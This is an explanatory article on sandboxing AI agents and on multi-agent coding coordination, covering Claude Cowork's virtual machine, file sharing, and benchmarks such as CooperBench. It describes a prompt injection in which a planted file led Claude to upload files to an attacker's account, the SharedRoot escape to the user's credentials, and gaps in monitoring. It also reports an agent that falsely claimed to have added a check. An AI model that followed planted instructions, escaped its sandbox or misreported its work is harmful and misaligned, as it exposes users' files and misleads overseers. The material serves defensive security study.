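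The virtual machine used Apple's Virtualization framework on Macs and Microsoft's hypervisor on Windows. It had its own Linux kernel, file system and process list. If a user, Ana, connected ~/Invoices on her Mac, the virtual machine could use that folder and .claude, a folder of settings, but "nothing else on the host is visible", according to Anthropic's account from May 2026. Ana's passwords stayed in the keychain, the Mac's password store. The virtual machine received only a token with limited rights for that session, and revoking it did not affect Ana's own login.

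The agent could still damage every file in ~/Invoices. Ana wants it to change those files, so the virtual machine can only confine the damage to that folder.

### How a Mac folder appears in a Linux guest

A guest's kernel normally sees only the guest's own disks. Cowork gave it access to the Mac's files through virtio-fs, a method of sharing host folders with a virtual machine. When a program in the guest reads march.pdf from the shared folder, the request takes this route:

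1. The program makes a system call to its own kernel, the guest's.
2. The guest's kernel checks the program's permissions and places a request in memory that the host can also read.
3. A process on the host, part of the virtual machine software, picks up the request and opens the real file with an ordinary system call to the host's kernel.
4. The host process puts the contents into the guest's memory, and the guest's kernel passes them to the program.

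The guest's kernel checks which guest users may open the file. The host's kernel checks only whether the host process may open it, and on a Mac that process normally runs under the account of the logged-in user. Within the shared folder, the guest can therefore open every file that Ana can, and no others.

If the host process has more rights than the user, so does the guest. For this reason, ccvm, another virtual-machine sandbox for agents, will not run as the host's administrator. Otherwise, the guest could create administrator-owned files in the user's folder.

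Sharing files this way slows file access, because many operations need a round trip to the host. Reading a large PDF takes few requests, but searching 50,000 small files takes at least one per file. If every file took an extra 0.1 milliseconds, the search would take five seconds longer. The guest's kernel can avoid many of these requests by using its own cache, but it may then return an old version of a file that Ana has just edited on the Mac.

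File locks can fail too. A program locks a file to stop other programs from changing it at the same time. In some configurations, the guest's kernel handles its programs' locks without passing them to the host. The agent and Ana's accounting program may then both lock the same invoice database and write to it at once, which can corrupt it.

Change notifications are a third difficulty. A program can register with the kernel to be notified when a file changes, and web developers use this to reload a page after each edit. But when Ana edits a shared file on the Mac, the change doesn't pass through the guest's kernel, so programs in the guest may never be notified. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, tested five virtual-machine sandboxes for Macs, and no notification arrived in any of them. Programs can check the files at regular intervals instead, but on a shared folder every check may cause another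 request to the host.

### Read, write, and write without deleting

Cowork can connect a folder in three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Ana might choose read-only for last year's tax records and read-write without deletion for this year's invoices, which she wants the agent to rename and correct but never delete.

Ordinary Unix permissions can't express the third mode, because the right to create files in a folder is also the right to delete them. The software that carries out the agent's requests therefore has to detect and block deletions. It also needs a rule for renaming, since many programs save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. Blocking deletion still can't prevent every loss, because an agent that is allowed to edit an invoice can also erase its text.

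In companies, administrators can limit which folders employees may connect. Anthropic gives this example for its desktop app on other companies' AI platforms:

```
[{"path": "~/Documents/Claude"},
 {"path": "/Volumes/Shared/Reference", "mode": "ro"}]
```

Employees can then connect their own Claude folder with full access and a shared reference folder as read-only. Anthropic advises administrators not to list the whole home folder, because it contains SSH keys and the scripts that run when a terminal opens.

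These limits depend on how the software checks a path. Suppose ~/Invoices contains a symbolic link called "old" that points to ~/.ssh, the folder with Ana's keys. The path ~/Invoices/old/id_rsa starts with the name of a permitted folder, so a check that only compares text would accept it. The operating system would then follow the link and open the private key. The software must therefore follow all links and resolve every ".." to find the real location before comparing it with the list.

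Programs in the guest are less affected, because the guest's kernel follows links within its own file tree, where Ana's .ssh folder should not exist. Software that opens files directly on the host is at greater risk, and Anthropic later moved part of Cowork to the host.

### What Anthropic moved out of the virtual machine

The agent loop is the program that sends the conversation to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. In the first version of Cowork, the loop ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork could not answer the user if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left shell commands and other code in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, commands return "workspace unavailable", but Claude can still work with files and web pages and help the user find the fault.

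Anthropic calls the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and servers the agent's code can reach. That is a fair description of commands, but the loop also reads and writes files in the connected folders itself, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, and only a permission check in the application limits this. A mistake in that check could expose any file Ana can open, since no hypervisor separates the loop from the rest of her files. Claude Code's built-in file tools, which run outside its command sandbox, have the same weakness. This weakness may matter more in Cowork, because much office work is reading and editing documents, which needs no commands.

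The split can also confuse users. On Windows, the virtual machine can reach a network drive only if the drive was connected when the virtual machine started. If Ana connects a drive later, the agent's file tools can open a spreadsheet on it, but a script the agent writes to analyse the spreadsheet can't find the file.

Anthropic moved local MCP servers to the host as well. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to the machine could break the software they depended on. Some also had to work with programs on the host, such as a database, so they could not have run in the guest. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. They have the user's full access, as they do in Claude Code.

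### A virtual machine is opaque to security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their employees' computers to detect suspicious activity, such as a program that reads many password files. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. EDR software detects the whole virtual machine as a single process and cannot detect the programs and files inside it.

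Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's actions afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. An agent restricted by bubblewrap or Seatbelt is easier to monitor because its commands run as ordinary processes on the host. A company that chooses the virtual machine gets a separate kernel but must rely on Anthropic's logs to see what happened inside it.

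### Stolen files at an approved address

A security researcher outside Anthropic found a way to steal files from Cowork without leaving the virtual machine. A malicious file in the connected folder contained hidden instructions for Claude and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Following the instructions, Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account.

The upload went to api.anthropic.com, which Cowork must reach to use the model. The proxy checked only the destination, so it allowed the request. Anthropic concluded that allowing an address permits everything a program can do there, including, in this case, storing files in anyone's account.

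Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, which passes requests to its service only if they carry the session's own token. It placed the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. However, an agent with administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

### SharedRoot

Such rights also mattered in SharedRoot, an escape that the security company Accomplish AI published on 23 July 2026. The company's researchers connected one folder to a new Cowork session on a Mac and sent one short message. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the agent then read and changed files far outside that folder, and the user saw no permission prompt. The agent could reach SSH keys, cloud passwords and everything else the logged-in user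 could open.

The researchers found that Cowork shared the Mac's whole file system with the guest and made the share writable. Inside the guest, only root was supposed to have access to the share, and Claude's commands ran as an ordinary user. But a known flaw in the guest's Linux kernel allowed an ordinary user to become root. The agent could then use the share without breaking the hypervisor, and the host process opened Ana's files for it just as it would have opened her invoices.

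This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that nothing else on the host was visible. If the researchers are right, that statement was true at most for an ordinary user in the guest. Anthropic was describing the first version of Cowork and the researchers tested a later one, so the design may have changed. But Anthropic also says that a compromised Claude should be able to reach only the connected folder. It lists six isolation mechanisms and expects two of them to hold even if the agent becomes root in the guest. The limit on folders did not hold in the version the researchers tested.

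Convenience may be the reason for sharing so much. Cowork's virtual machine can keep running between sessions, and users may connect a new folder at any time. If the whole disk is already available to the guest, the software can show the agent a new folder without restarting the machine. It is safer to share only the folders the user has selected, as ccvm does with the current directory. An agent that becomes root in such a guest still can't open other files on the host unless it also breaks the host process or the hypervisor.

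Accomplish AI told Anthropic about the problem before publishing it. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and released no specific fix, according to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*. The kernel flaw had been patched in mid-June. Updating the guest's kernel would block this route to root, but it would not protect against similar flaws as long as the share remained. The researchers advised people who still ran Cowork locally to restrict the shared file systems themselves, a difficult task for the office workers Anthropic built the product for.

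Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 Mac users who ran Cowork locally were exposed. Neither outlet reports an attack on any of them. An attacker would have had to get Claude to carry out the escape. The researchers typed the message themselves, but the theft through api.anthropic.com showed that Claude can also follow instructions in a file in the connected folder.

### Cowork moves to Anthropic's servers

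Both outlets note that Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, which avoids this escape. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (2026) described the change on 7 July, more than two weeks before the report was published, so it was not simply a reaction to the report. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic gave other reasons, collected in Willison's *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026). He said users disliked the virtual machine's use of disk space and battery power and its effect on speed, and their tasks stopped when they closed their laptops.

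On 6 October 2026, Anthropic stopped letting users on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans choose where new tasks run. These tasks now run in the cloud, and only tasks that users had already started on their own computers stay there. Team and Enterprise customers can still choose, according to Clubic's *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC*.

Each cloud session has its own sandbox, which Anthropic deletes when the session ends. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that these sandboxes share no state. All their network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, so an agent that becomes root inside the sandbox can't reconfigure the proxy.

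The sandbox has no shared folder on Ana's Mac. If the agent needs an invoice, it sends a request to the Claude desktop app, which checks that the file is in a connected folder and then opens it. An agent that escapes from its sandbox would be on one of Anthropic's servers rather than on Ana's computer. But the desktop app still runs with Ana's permissions, so the safety of her other files now depends on its path check.

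The table shows where each part of Cowork runs in the three designs.

| | First version | Later local version | Cloud version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | virtual machine | user's computer | Anthropic's servers |
| Commands | virtual machine | virtual machine | sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Access to user's files | shared folder | shared folder for commands, direct access for file tools | requests to the desktop app |
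| Local MCP servers | mostly virtual machine | user's computer | user's computer, through the desktop app |
| Typical interruption | machine fails, nothing works | machine fails, commands stop | app closed, local files unavailable |

The cloud version is less private than the local one. According to Clubic, the desktop app sends a copy of every file the agent uses to Anthropic's servers, where it stays until the user deletes the session. In the local version, the model also ran on Anthropic's servers, but it received only the text it had to read. A script could process a thousand invoices on Ana's Mac and send the model just the total, whereas the cloud version has to upload all the invoices first. Companies' security software can't monitor activity inside the cloud sandbox, though Anthropic has since added Cowork's activity to the records that its business customers can retrieve.

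### SideKernel

Prasakis, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, built SideKernel for programmers who want to keep the agent on their own Mac. It runs all of Claude Code in a microVM, much as the first version of Cowork ran its agent loop inside the virtual machine. When the user types `sclaude` in a project folder, SideKernel starts a new microVM, shares that folder with it through virtio-fs and opens Claude Code.

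SideKernel automatically shares only the current folder with the guest. If the agent needs another file, it runs a command called sk-drop inside the guest. A window then appears on the Mac, outside the sandbox, and SideKernel brings the file into the guest only if the user approves. Approving each file takes more effort than sharing the whole disk, but the agent gets only one additional file at a time, and the approval doesn't depend on the guest's kernel.

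The agent's Anthropic credentials also stay outside the microVM, except briefly during the first login. A proxy on the host adds them to the agent's requests. The user can block the microVM's network access to everything except api.anthropic.com, the address the attacker used to take files out of Cowork. Prasakis doesn't say whether SideKernel's proxy would reject a request that carries somebody else's key.

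Each microVM is temporary, but the `save` command stores installed packages and changed settings in an image that later sandboxes use, so the user doesn't have to set everything up again. The sandboxes then share state, so if the user saves a harmful package in one session, it will be there in the next.

### Nineteen of 23 tests

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes for Macs on 23 feature tests. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. Nine tests covered sharing between the Mac and the guest, including creating and deleting files from both sides, following a symbolic link, and checking that a 10 GB file arrived intact.

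SideKernel passed eight of these nine tests and Docker Sandboxes passed six. Both passed six of the seven file tests, failing only the one on change notifications, but only SideKernel passed the two copy-and-paste tests. In Microsandbox and SmolVM, file permissions did not carry over between the Mac and the guest, so a script marked as executable on one side may not run on the other.

Prasakis wrote the tests, built one of the products and scored all of them, and he acknowledges the risk of bias. The tests do not measure speed, although virtio-fs can slow down projects with many small files. They also do not include an attempt to escape. The argument for SideKernel's security rests on its design, which nobody has formally reviewed.

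A Linux guest also limits what an agent can do on a Mac. For example, an agent in SideKernel can edit a Mac application's code but can't run the application to test it. Seatbelt doesn't have this limitation, because the agent's commands run on the Mac itself.

### How many people use a sandbox?

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Among the agent users, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one. Among those who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, and nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

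Prasakis expects the true share of sandbox users to be lower, because he recruited people through his own contacts, a start-up community and a university course, and a third of the agent users worked in security. But the survey's wording may have made the share too low. Seven of the 35 who had "never" used a sandbox said one reason was that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If they had it turned on, counting them as users would raise the share to 33 of 68, or 49%. With so few respondents, neither figure is a good estimate for programmers in general.

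The answers about difficulties are more useful for judging the design. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with network connections, eight had to set up all their tools again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only three said the sandbox itself crashed or broke.

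## Many agents working on one code base

Separate sandboxes stop agents from overwriting each other's files, but agents that write the same program eventually have to combine their changes, usually with git. Each agent works in its own copy of the repository, called a clone, and records its changes as commits. It then pushes the commits to a central repository, and the other agents fetch them from it, so the agents still share this repository however well they are otherwise isolated.

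### Anthropic's C compiler

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The compiler had to be able to build the Linux kernel. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, wrote in Rust and had no internet access. Carlini described the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published that February.

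Each agent ran in its own Docker container, with the central repository mounted at /upstream. The agents had no other means of communication, and no agent managed the rest. Each session followed the same cycle:

1. The agent clones the repository into /workspace, a directory in its own container.
2. It chooses a task and claims it by adding a small text file to the repository, such as current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt.
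3. It writes and tests the code.
4. It fetches the other agents' new commits and merges them with its own.
5. It pushes the result and removes the text file, which releases the task.
6. A loop starts a new session in a fresh container.

The text file works as a lock because git normally rejects a push if the central repository has commits that the agent's clone lacks. If two agents claim the same task at once, the first push succeeds and the second fails. The second agent then has to fetch the new commits, which show that the task is taken, and it chooses another. The two files need different contents, such as the agents' names. If they were identical, git would merge them without reporting a conflict, and both agents could start on the task.

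Carlini turned off permission prompts, so the containers had to limit the damage from mistakes. He once saw an agent run `pkill -9 bash`, which killed every bash shell it could reach, including the loop that kept the agent running. In a container with its own process list, this command cannot stop the other agents.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It relies on GCC, an established free compiler, for one part of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and compared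 it to "a competent textbook implementation".

Merge conflicts were frequent, but according to Carlini the agents could resolve them. When the sixteen agents started on the Linux kernel, they got no further than one agent would have. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test or a different small program to compile. The kernel was one large task, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes.

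Carlini solved this by dividing up the search for bugs. A new test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel failed, the bug had to involve the selected files, and the agent could narrow the selection. Each agent had a different selection, so the agents found different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler had built two particular files, and finding those pairs took an additional search.

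Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to block commits that did this. A single agent can also break old features, and Carlini did not have one agent write the compiler alone for comparison. The project shows that agents can write a large program this way, but not how much they gained from working in parallel.

### A lost update and three ways to prevent it

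A lost update is one kind of overwriting. Suppose Ana has two agents working on her web shop, and both can write to the same copy of pages.txt, which lists the shop's pages.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | pages.txt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the file | | cart |
| 2 | | reads the file | cart |
| 3 | adds refunds and saves | | cart, refunds |
| 4 | | adds coupons and saves | cart, coupons |

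When two agents edit the same file, one can overwrite the other's work, deleting a refunds page for example, without either getting an error message. This can happen even when each agent made a correct change to the version it had read. Ordinary programs often write a file a fraction of a second after reading it, but an agent may spend minutes on other work in between, so collisions are much more likely.

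A lock prevents this by making agent B wait. Agent A takes the lock before it reads the file and releases it after saving, so B reads "cart, refunds" and adds coupons to that. The cost is the waiting. If every agent needs the lock for a share f of its working time, then

$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{1}{f}$$

because only one agent can hold the lock at a time. If f is one tenth, an eleventh agent adds nothing. An agent that crashes while holding the lock also blocks all the others until somebody removes it.

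With a version check, agents don't have to wait for each other. Suppose agents A and B both read version 7 of a file. A saves its change on the condition that the file is still at version 7, and the file becomes version 8. B's save has the same condition, so it fails, and B has to read version 8 and make its change again. Database programmers call this optimistic concurrency, because each program proceeds as if no other program will interfere.

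The cost is repeated work. If n agents start from the same version and every change conflicts with every other, only one agent succeeds in each round, and the n changes take

$$n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

attempts. For 16 agents, that is 136 attempts for 16 changes. Git's refusal of an outdated push is a version check on a whole branch, but it rarely costs this much, since git can combine changes to different parts of a file without the agent redoing them.

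The third method gives each file a fixed owner. Only agent A may change pages.txt, so agent B must ask A to add the coupons page. This prevents lost updates to the file as long as A makes one change at a time. However, B now depends on A, the owner of a file that many agents need to change gets a long list of requests, and a change that affects five files may need five agents.

A sandbox can enforce ownership by mounting each file read-only for every agent except its owner. *TeamBench* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems assign roles only in the prompt, so an agent can do another agent's work without anybody noticing. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes enforceable claims that can change as an agent discovers which files it needs, but its larger test is still planned.

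Giving each agent its own copy-on-write version of pages.txt would only postpone the problem until the merge.

### Why Cursor gave up locks

Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried a lock, then a version check, and then a division of roles.

At first, all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, using a lock to prevent two agents from claiming the same task. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three. By the formula above, this would happen if each agent needed the lock for a third to a half of its time.

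Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, and others tried to take a lock they already had. Some changed the file without locking it, which they could do because nothing enforced the lock. An ordinary program releases a lock because its programmer wrote code to do so, but these agents had to handle the lock correctly themselves each time.

Carlini doesn't report such delays with his 16 agents, perhaps because each of his locks covered only one task. An agent that found a task taken could work on another, whereas every agent at Cursor needed the same file.

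Cursor replaced the lock with a version check. Agents could read the shared file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. According to Lin, this was simpler and more robust. But the version check didn't make any agent responsible for hard problems, and the agents still avoided them and made small, safe changes. Lin attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy.

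Cursor then divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task and pushes its changes without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. Giving each worker a task is similar to giving each file an owner, except that a worker may have to change files that other workers are also changing.

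With this design, hundreds of workers pushed to the same branch with "minimal conflicts". In close to a week, they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Cursor had also tried an integrator agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because the other agents had to wait for it and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

Lin gives no count of conflicts and no comparison on the same task, so it's hard to tell how much the planners helped. His company also has an interest in showing that large groups of agents work. The report on the first design is more convincing because it describes a failure in detail.

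### RASER's shared queue

A lock causes less trouble if ordinary software handles it and holds it only briefly. *RASER* (Attar-Khorasani, Lieber and Ghiasvand, 2026) describes such a system for Slurm clusters. Each agent runs in its own cluster job, inside an Apptainer container with a separate workspace and home directory. The jobs share a task list, stored as a file on the cluster's shared file system.

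When an agent is ready for work, RASER's own program locks the list and claims a task. The program updates a timestamp while the agent works. If the timestamp stays unchanged for three minutes, another agent may take over the task. This prevents a crashed agent from blocking a task forever, which could have happened at Cursor.

The time limit introduces a different risk because, as the researchers note, it is hard to tell whether a model is thinking for a long time or is stuck. If RASER gives a slow agent's task to a second agent, both may finish it. They can't damage each other's workspaces, but one agent's work is wasted, and if both save their results under the same name, the later result replaces the earlier one. A version check when saving would prevent the overwrite.

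The researchers tested 15 agents on 60 real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. When each agent received four tasks in advance, the whole set took an average of 43.7 minutes over five runs. With RASER it took 26.7 minutes, or 39% less, because an agent that finished early could take another task. Part of the saving may also come from a difference in memory, since the agents with fixed tasks all had 2 GB, while RASER used agents with 1, 2 and 4 GB and gave crashed tasks to agents with more memory.

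The method also depends on the file system, because RASER locks files with `fcntl`, a standard system call, and the locks have to hold on every node. The researchers saw no delays at the lock with 15 agents but say that larger groups need testing. Their 60 tasks were independent, so no agent had to merge its work with another's.

### A conflict that git cannot detect

When git merges two agents' versions of a file, it compares both with the version they started from. If the agents changed different parts, git keeps both changes. If they changed the same lines in different ways, it reports a conflict. Git never runs the program, so it doesn't check whether the changes work together.

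Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example that would also fit Ana's shop. Agent A makes the shop faster by saving prices in memory after the first lookup. It knows that a saved price can become outdated, so it also changes the function that sets a price:

```
def price(item):
    if item not in saved:
        saved[item] = db.read(item)
    return saved[item]

def set_price(item, amount):
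    db.write(item, amount)
    saved.pop(item, None)
```

The last line deletes the saved price, so the next lookup gets the new one. Meanwhile, agent B adds a function for sales in a separate file. Its clone does not contain A's change, so it writes the new prices directly to the database:

```
def start_sale(prices):
    for item, amount in prices.items():
        db.write(item, amount)
```

Both agents' tests pass, and git merges the two changes without a conflict. A customer then looks at a mug that costs $10, and the shop saves the price. Ana starts a sale that reduces the mug's price to $8. The next customer still sees $10, because `start_sale` never deletes the saved price.

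Locking each file or giving it an owner would not have helped, because the agents edited different files. A version check on the whole repository gives agent B a chance to find the fault, because B has to merge A's change before pushing. To find it, B also has to rerun the tests after merging, and at least one test has to look up a price both before and after a sale.

Researchers distinguish textual, syntactic, build and semantic conflicts, according to *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026). Git detects only textual ones. A compiler or other build tool can find many syntactic and build conflicts. The conflict in Ana's shop is semantic, because the merged program runs but shows the wrong price.

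Xia and colleagues tested how often agents cause failures after a clean merge. They wrote 36 tasks around 12 functions in Django, a framework for building websites. In each task, a script changed how a function worked while an agent based on GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short message describing the finished change, 82% of the runs succeeded.

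The researchers had designed these tasks to fail, so they also tried 417 pairs of real changes that Django's developers had accepted. Only one of 834 runs produced a failure that was absent when the changes were tested separately. That rate may be too low for agents that push straight to a shared branch without review, because developers had already reviewed the Django changes and the researchers had excluded pairs whose original versions conflicted in git. The real frequency of these failures could be anywhere between the two results, and finding it would require records of unreviewed work.

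### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents sharing a job with one agent doing all of it. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task consists of two features that can work together but affect related code. In 77% of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflict in git.

In the paired tests, each agent had one feature to write and worked in its own container. It couldn't see the other agent's files, but the two could send each other messages at any time. Each agent could take up to 100 actions. The researchers then merged the two results, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts if git's methods did not produce a working version. A task counted as solved only if the merged program passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent wrote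 both features in one workspace.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 4.6 |

Dividing the work made every model perform worse. The difficulty of the programming explains only part of this, because the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could write its own feature. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, compared with three out of ten for agents. Khatua and colleagues report both results in the version of their paper for the COLM conference in October 2026.

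A smaller test with 46 tasks suggests that larger groups do even worse. Two agents solved 68.6%, three solved 46.5% and four solved 30.0%. Some decline would be normal if each extra agent also added a feature that could fail. But if each feature succeeded independently 83% of the time, which matches the result for two agents, four agents should still have solved about 47%.

Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but they didn't improve the final result. With GPT-5, the share of tasks solved using only an ordinary git merge rose from 13.9% to 20.4% when agents could send messages. When the researchers also applied their other merging methods, the share was 27.9% with or without messages. The agents agreed on who would edit which lines but often not on what the code should do, which leads to the same kind of failure as in Ana's shop.

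Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts to find out why they had failed. In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work but the other agent continued as if that work didn't exist. Another 32% involved broken promises. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not have noticed, because the agents worked in separate containers, which protected each agent's files but also hid them from the other. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

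Sometimes the agents did see a conflict coming. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner not to add a certain block of code, because both versions would then contain it. The partner replied that it would add the whole block.

### Newer models and a better division of work

In May 2026, the CooperBench team published results for GPT-5.5. The agents could now exchange code through git as well as send messages, and the difference between the results for one agent and two became much smaller. The team also tried a setup with a shared task list and a shared notes folder, in which a lead agent wrote one feature and then combined it with the other agent's.

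*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found faults in 183 of the 652 tasks. In one, the instructions called a setting `compress`, but the tests expected `compression`. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-5.5 solved with the faulty ones included and with them removed. The lead agent's results come from a version with fewer rules for reporting progress, which did slightly better.

| | All 652 tasks | 469 tasks without known faults |
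|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.5 | 66.3 |
| Two equal agents with git | 50.5 | 59.1 |
| Lead agent and second agent | 61.8 | 74.4 |

The order is the same in both columns, so faulty tasks don't explain why equal agents do worse than a single agent. But they may have lowered all the scores, including those of the older models. The human developers could hardly have solved 90% of a random selection if more than a quarter of the tasks were faulty, so the researchers may have given them a selection with fewer faulty tasks.

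In 32% of the tasks, the two equal agents used Git to copy each other's code until their versions were identical, which could erase one of the two features. The lead agent avoided this but took longer, because it worked for about two more minutes after the second agent had finished. In a test on 50 tasks, success fell from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46 without the shared notes folder and to 20 of 48 without the task list. Agents in separate containers thus did better with some well-organized shared state.

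Du and colleagues' system, Relic, turns repeated problems into rules that its software enforces, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent solved 26, two equal agents solved 13, and two agents with Relic solved 28. The difference between 26 and 28 could easily be chance, but the improvement over 13 is large. Relic's developers also compared it with the lead agent on a larger set of tasks, some of which they chose to exclude. On the 469 that remained, Relic scored 79.1% and beat the lead agent, but with the excluded tasks counted, the two systems were about equal.

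More capable models have not solved this problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares several models on tasks whose changes contradict each other. A single agent using Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% of the tasks, but agents working in parallel without knowing of each other solved only 16 to 28%, whichever model they used. Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them communicate cost more and recovered only part of the loss.

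Planning work in advance seems to help more than warning agents once they have started. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), nine scripted scenarios produced 13 merge conflicts without coordination, 12 with warnings and none with a planner that scheduled the work. The warnings came too late when agents were already editing the same file. In a test with real agents, Claude Opus 4.8 failed every time without the planner and succeeded every time with it. But the scenarios were built around conflicts, so an ordinary project would probably gain less.

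A single handover from one agent to the next also recovered most or all of the loss in the tests with contradictory changes. The second agent can read the finished code instead of relying on a description, but it has to wait for the first to finish, which loses much of the time parallel work was supposed to save.

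## Copy-on-write branches of a file system for parallel attempts

When several agents attempt the same task, the user can keep the best result and throw the rest away. Nobody has to combine their work, as they would if each agent had written part of a program. Suppose the cart in Ana's shop sometimes shows the wrong total, and she has three agents each try to fix it. She wants to keep one fix that passes the tests and leave nothing from the other two attempts in her project.

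*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), from the developers of Sandlock, proposes an operating-system feature for this called a branch context. It combines a private copy-on-write view of a folder with the group of processes that work on it. Their file system, BranchFS, already provides the private view. A new system call, branch(), would manage the processes.

### The life of a branch

1. Fork: a program creates several branches of a folder. The folder becomes read-only while they exist.
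2. Explore: an agent works in each branch, and BranchFS stores each branch's changes separately.
3. Commit or abort: if an attempt succeeds, BranchFS applies its changes to the original folder. If it fails, BranchFS deletes them.

When the first branch commits, the others become invalid because they started from a version of the project that is now out of date. An agent still working in an invalid branch gets an error at its next file operation. Aborting a branch doesn't affect the others.

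Branches can also have their own branches. One of Ana's agents could try two variants of its fix and commit the better one to its own branch. Her project would not change until that branch was committed too.

Because the original is frozen, Ana can't edit her project through BranchFS while the agents work. She could presumably still change the files at their ordinary path, but the agents would then see a mixture of old and new files.

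The software's documentation differs from the paper on what happens to losing branches. In an example in Multikernel's *BranchFS* (2026), one agent commits and the other's branch "still works", whereas the paper and later slides by Wang and Zheng describe an error. If the second agent could commit later, it could cause a lost update like the one in the previous section.

### Three attempts at a 1 GB project

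Ana's project takes up 1 GB, most of it installed packages. These commands prepare three attempts:

```
branchfs mount --base ~/shop /mnt/work
branchfs create fix-a /mnt/work
branchfs create fix-b /mnt/work
branchfs create fix-c /mnt/work
```

BranchFS uses FUSE, which lets an ordinary program handle file requests, so Ana needs no administrator rights. Each `create` command makes an empty folder for one branch's changes. The first agent works in /mnt/work/@fix-a and sees the complete project there. The agent could also open the other two branches, so each agent needs a mount namespace that contains only its own branch.

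When an agent first changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the branch's folder and makes the change there. When an agent opens a file, BranchFS looks in the branch's folder first and then in the original project. If an agent deletes a file, BranchFS stores a marker called a tombstone. Without it, BranchFS would still find the file in the original project.

After some work, the agents might see these files:

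| File | Original project | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cart.js | original | A's version | B's version | original |
| old_cart.js | original | deleted | original | original |
| rounding.js | absent | absent | absent | C's new file |

If the changed and new files in each attempt total 2 MB, the three branches add about 6 MB to the disk. Three full copies of the project would add 3 GB.

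If attempt B passes the tests first, BranchFS carries out B's deletions and then copies its 2 MB into ~/shop. If it made the deletions last, it could remove a file that the agent had deleted and then recreated. Wang and Zheng call the commit atomic, meaning either all of the changes take effect or none do, but they report no test in which the machine fails halfway through.

The saving is smaller when agents change large files. If the project includes a 300 MB database and an agent changes one byte of it, BranchFS copies all 300 MB. Btrfs, a Linux file system with built-in copy-on-write, would copy only about 4 KB, but the disk must be formatted with it.

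### The cost of creating and committing a branch

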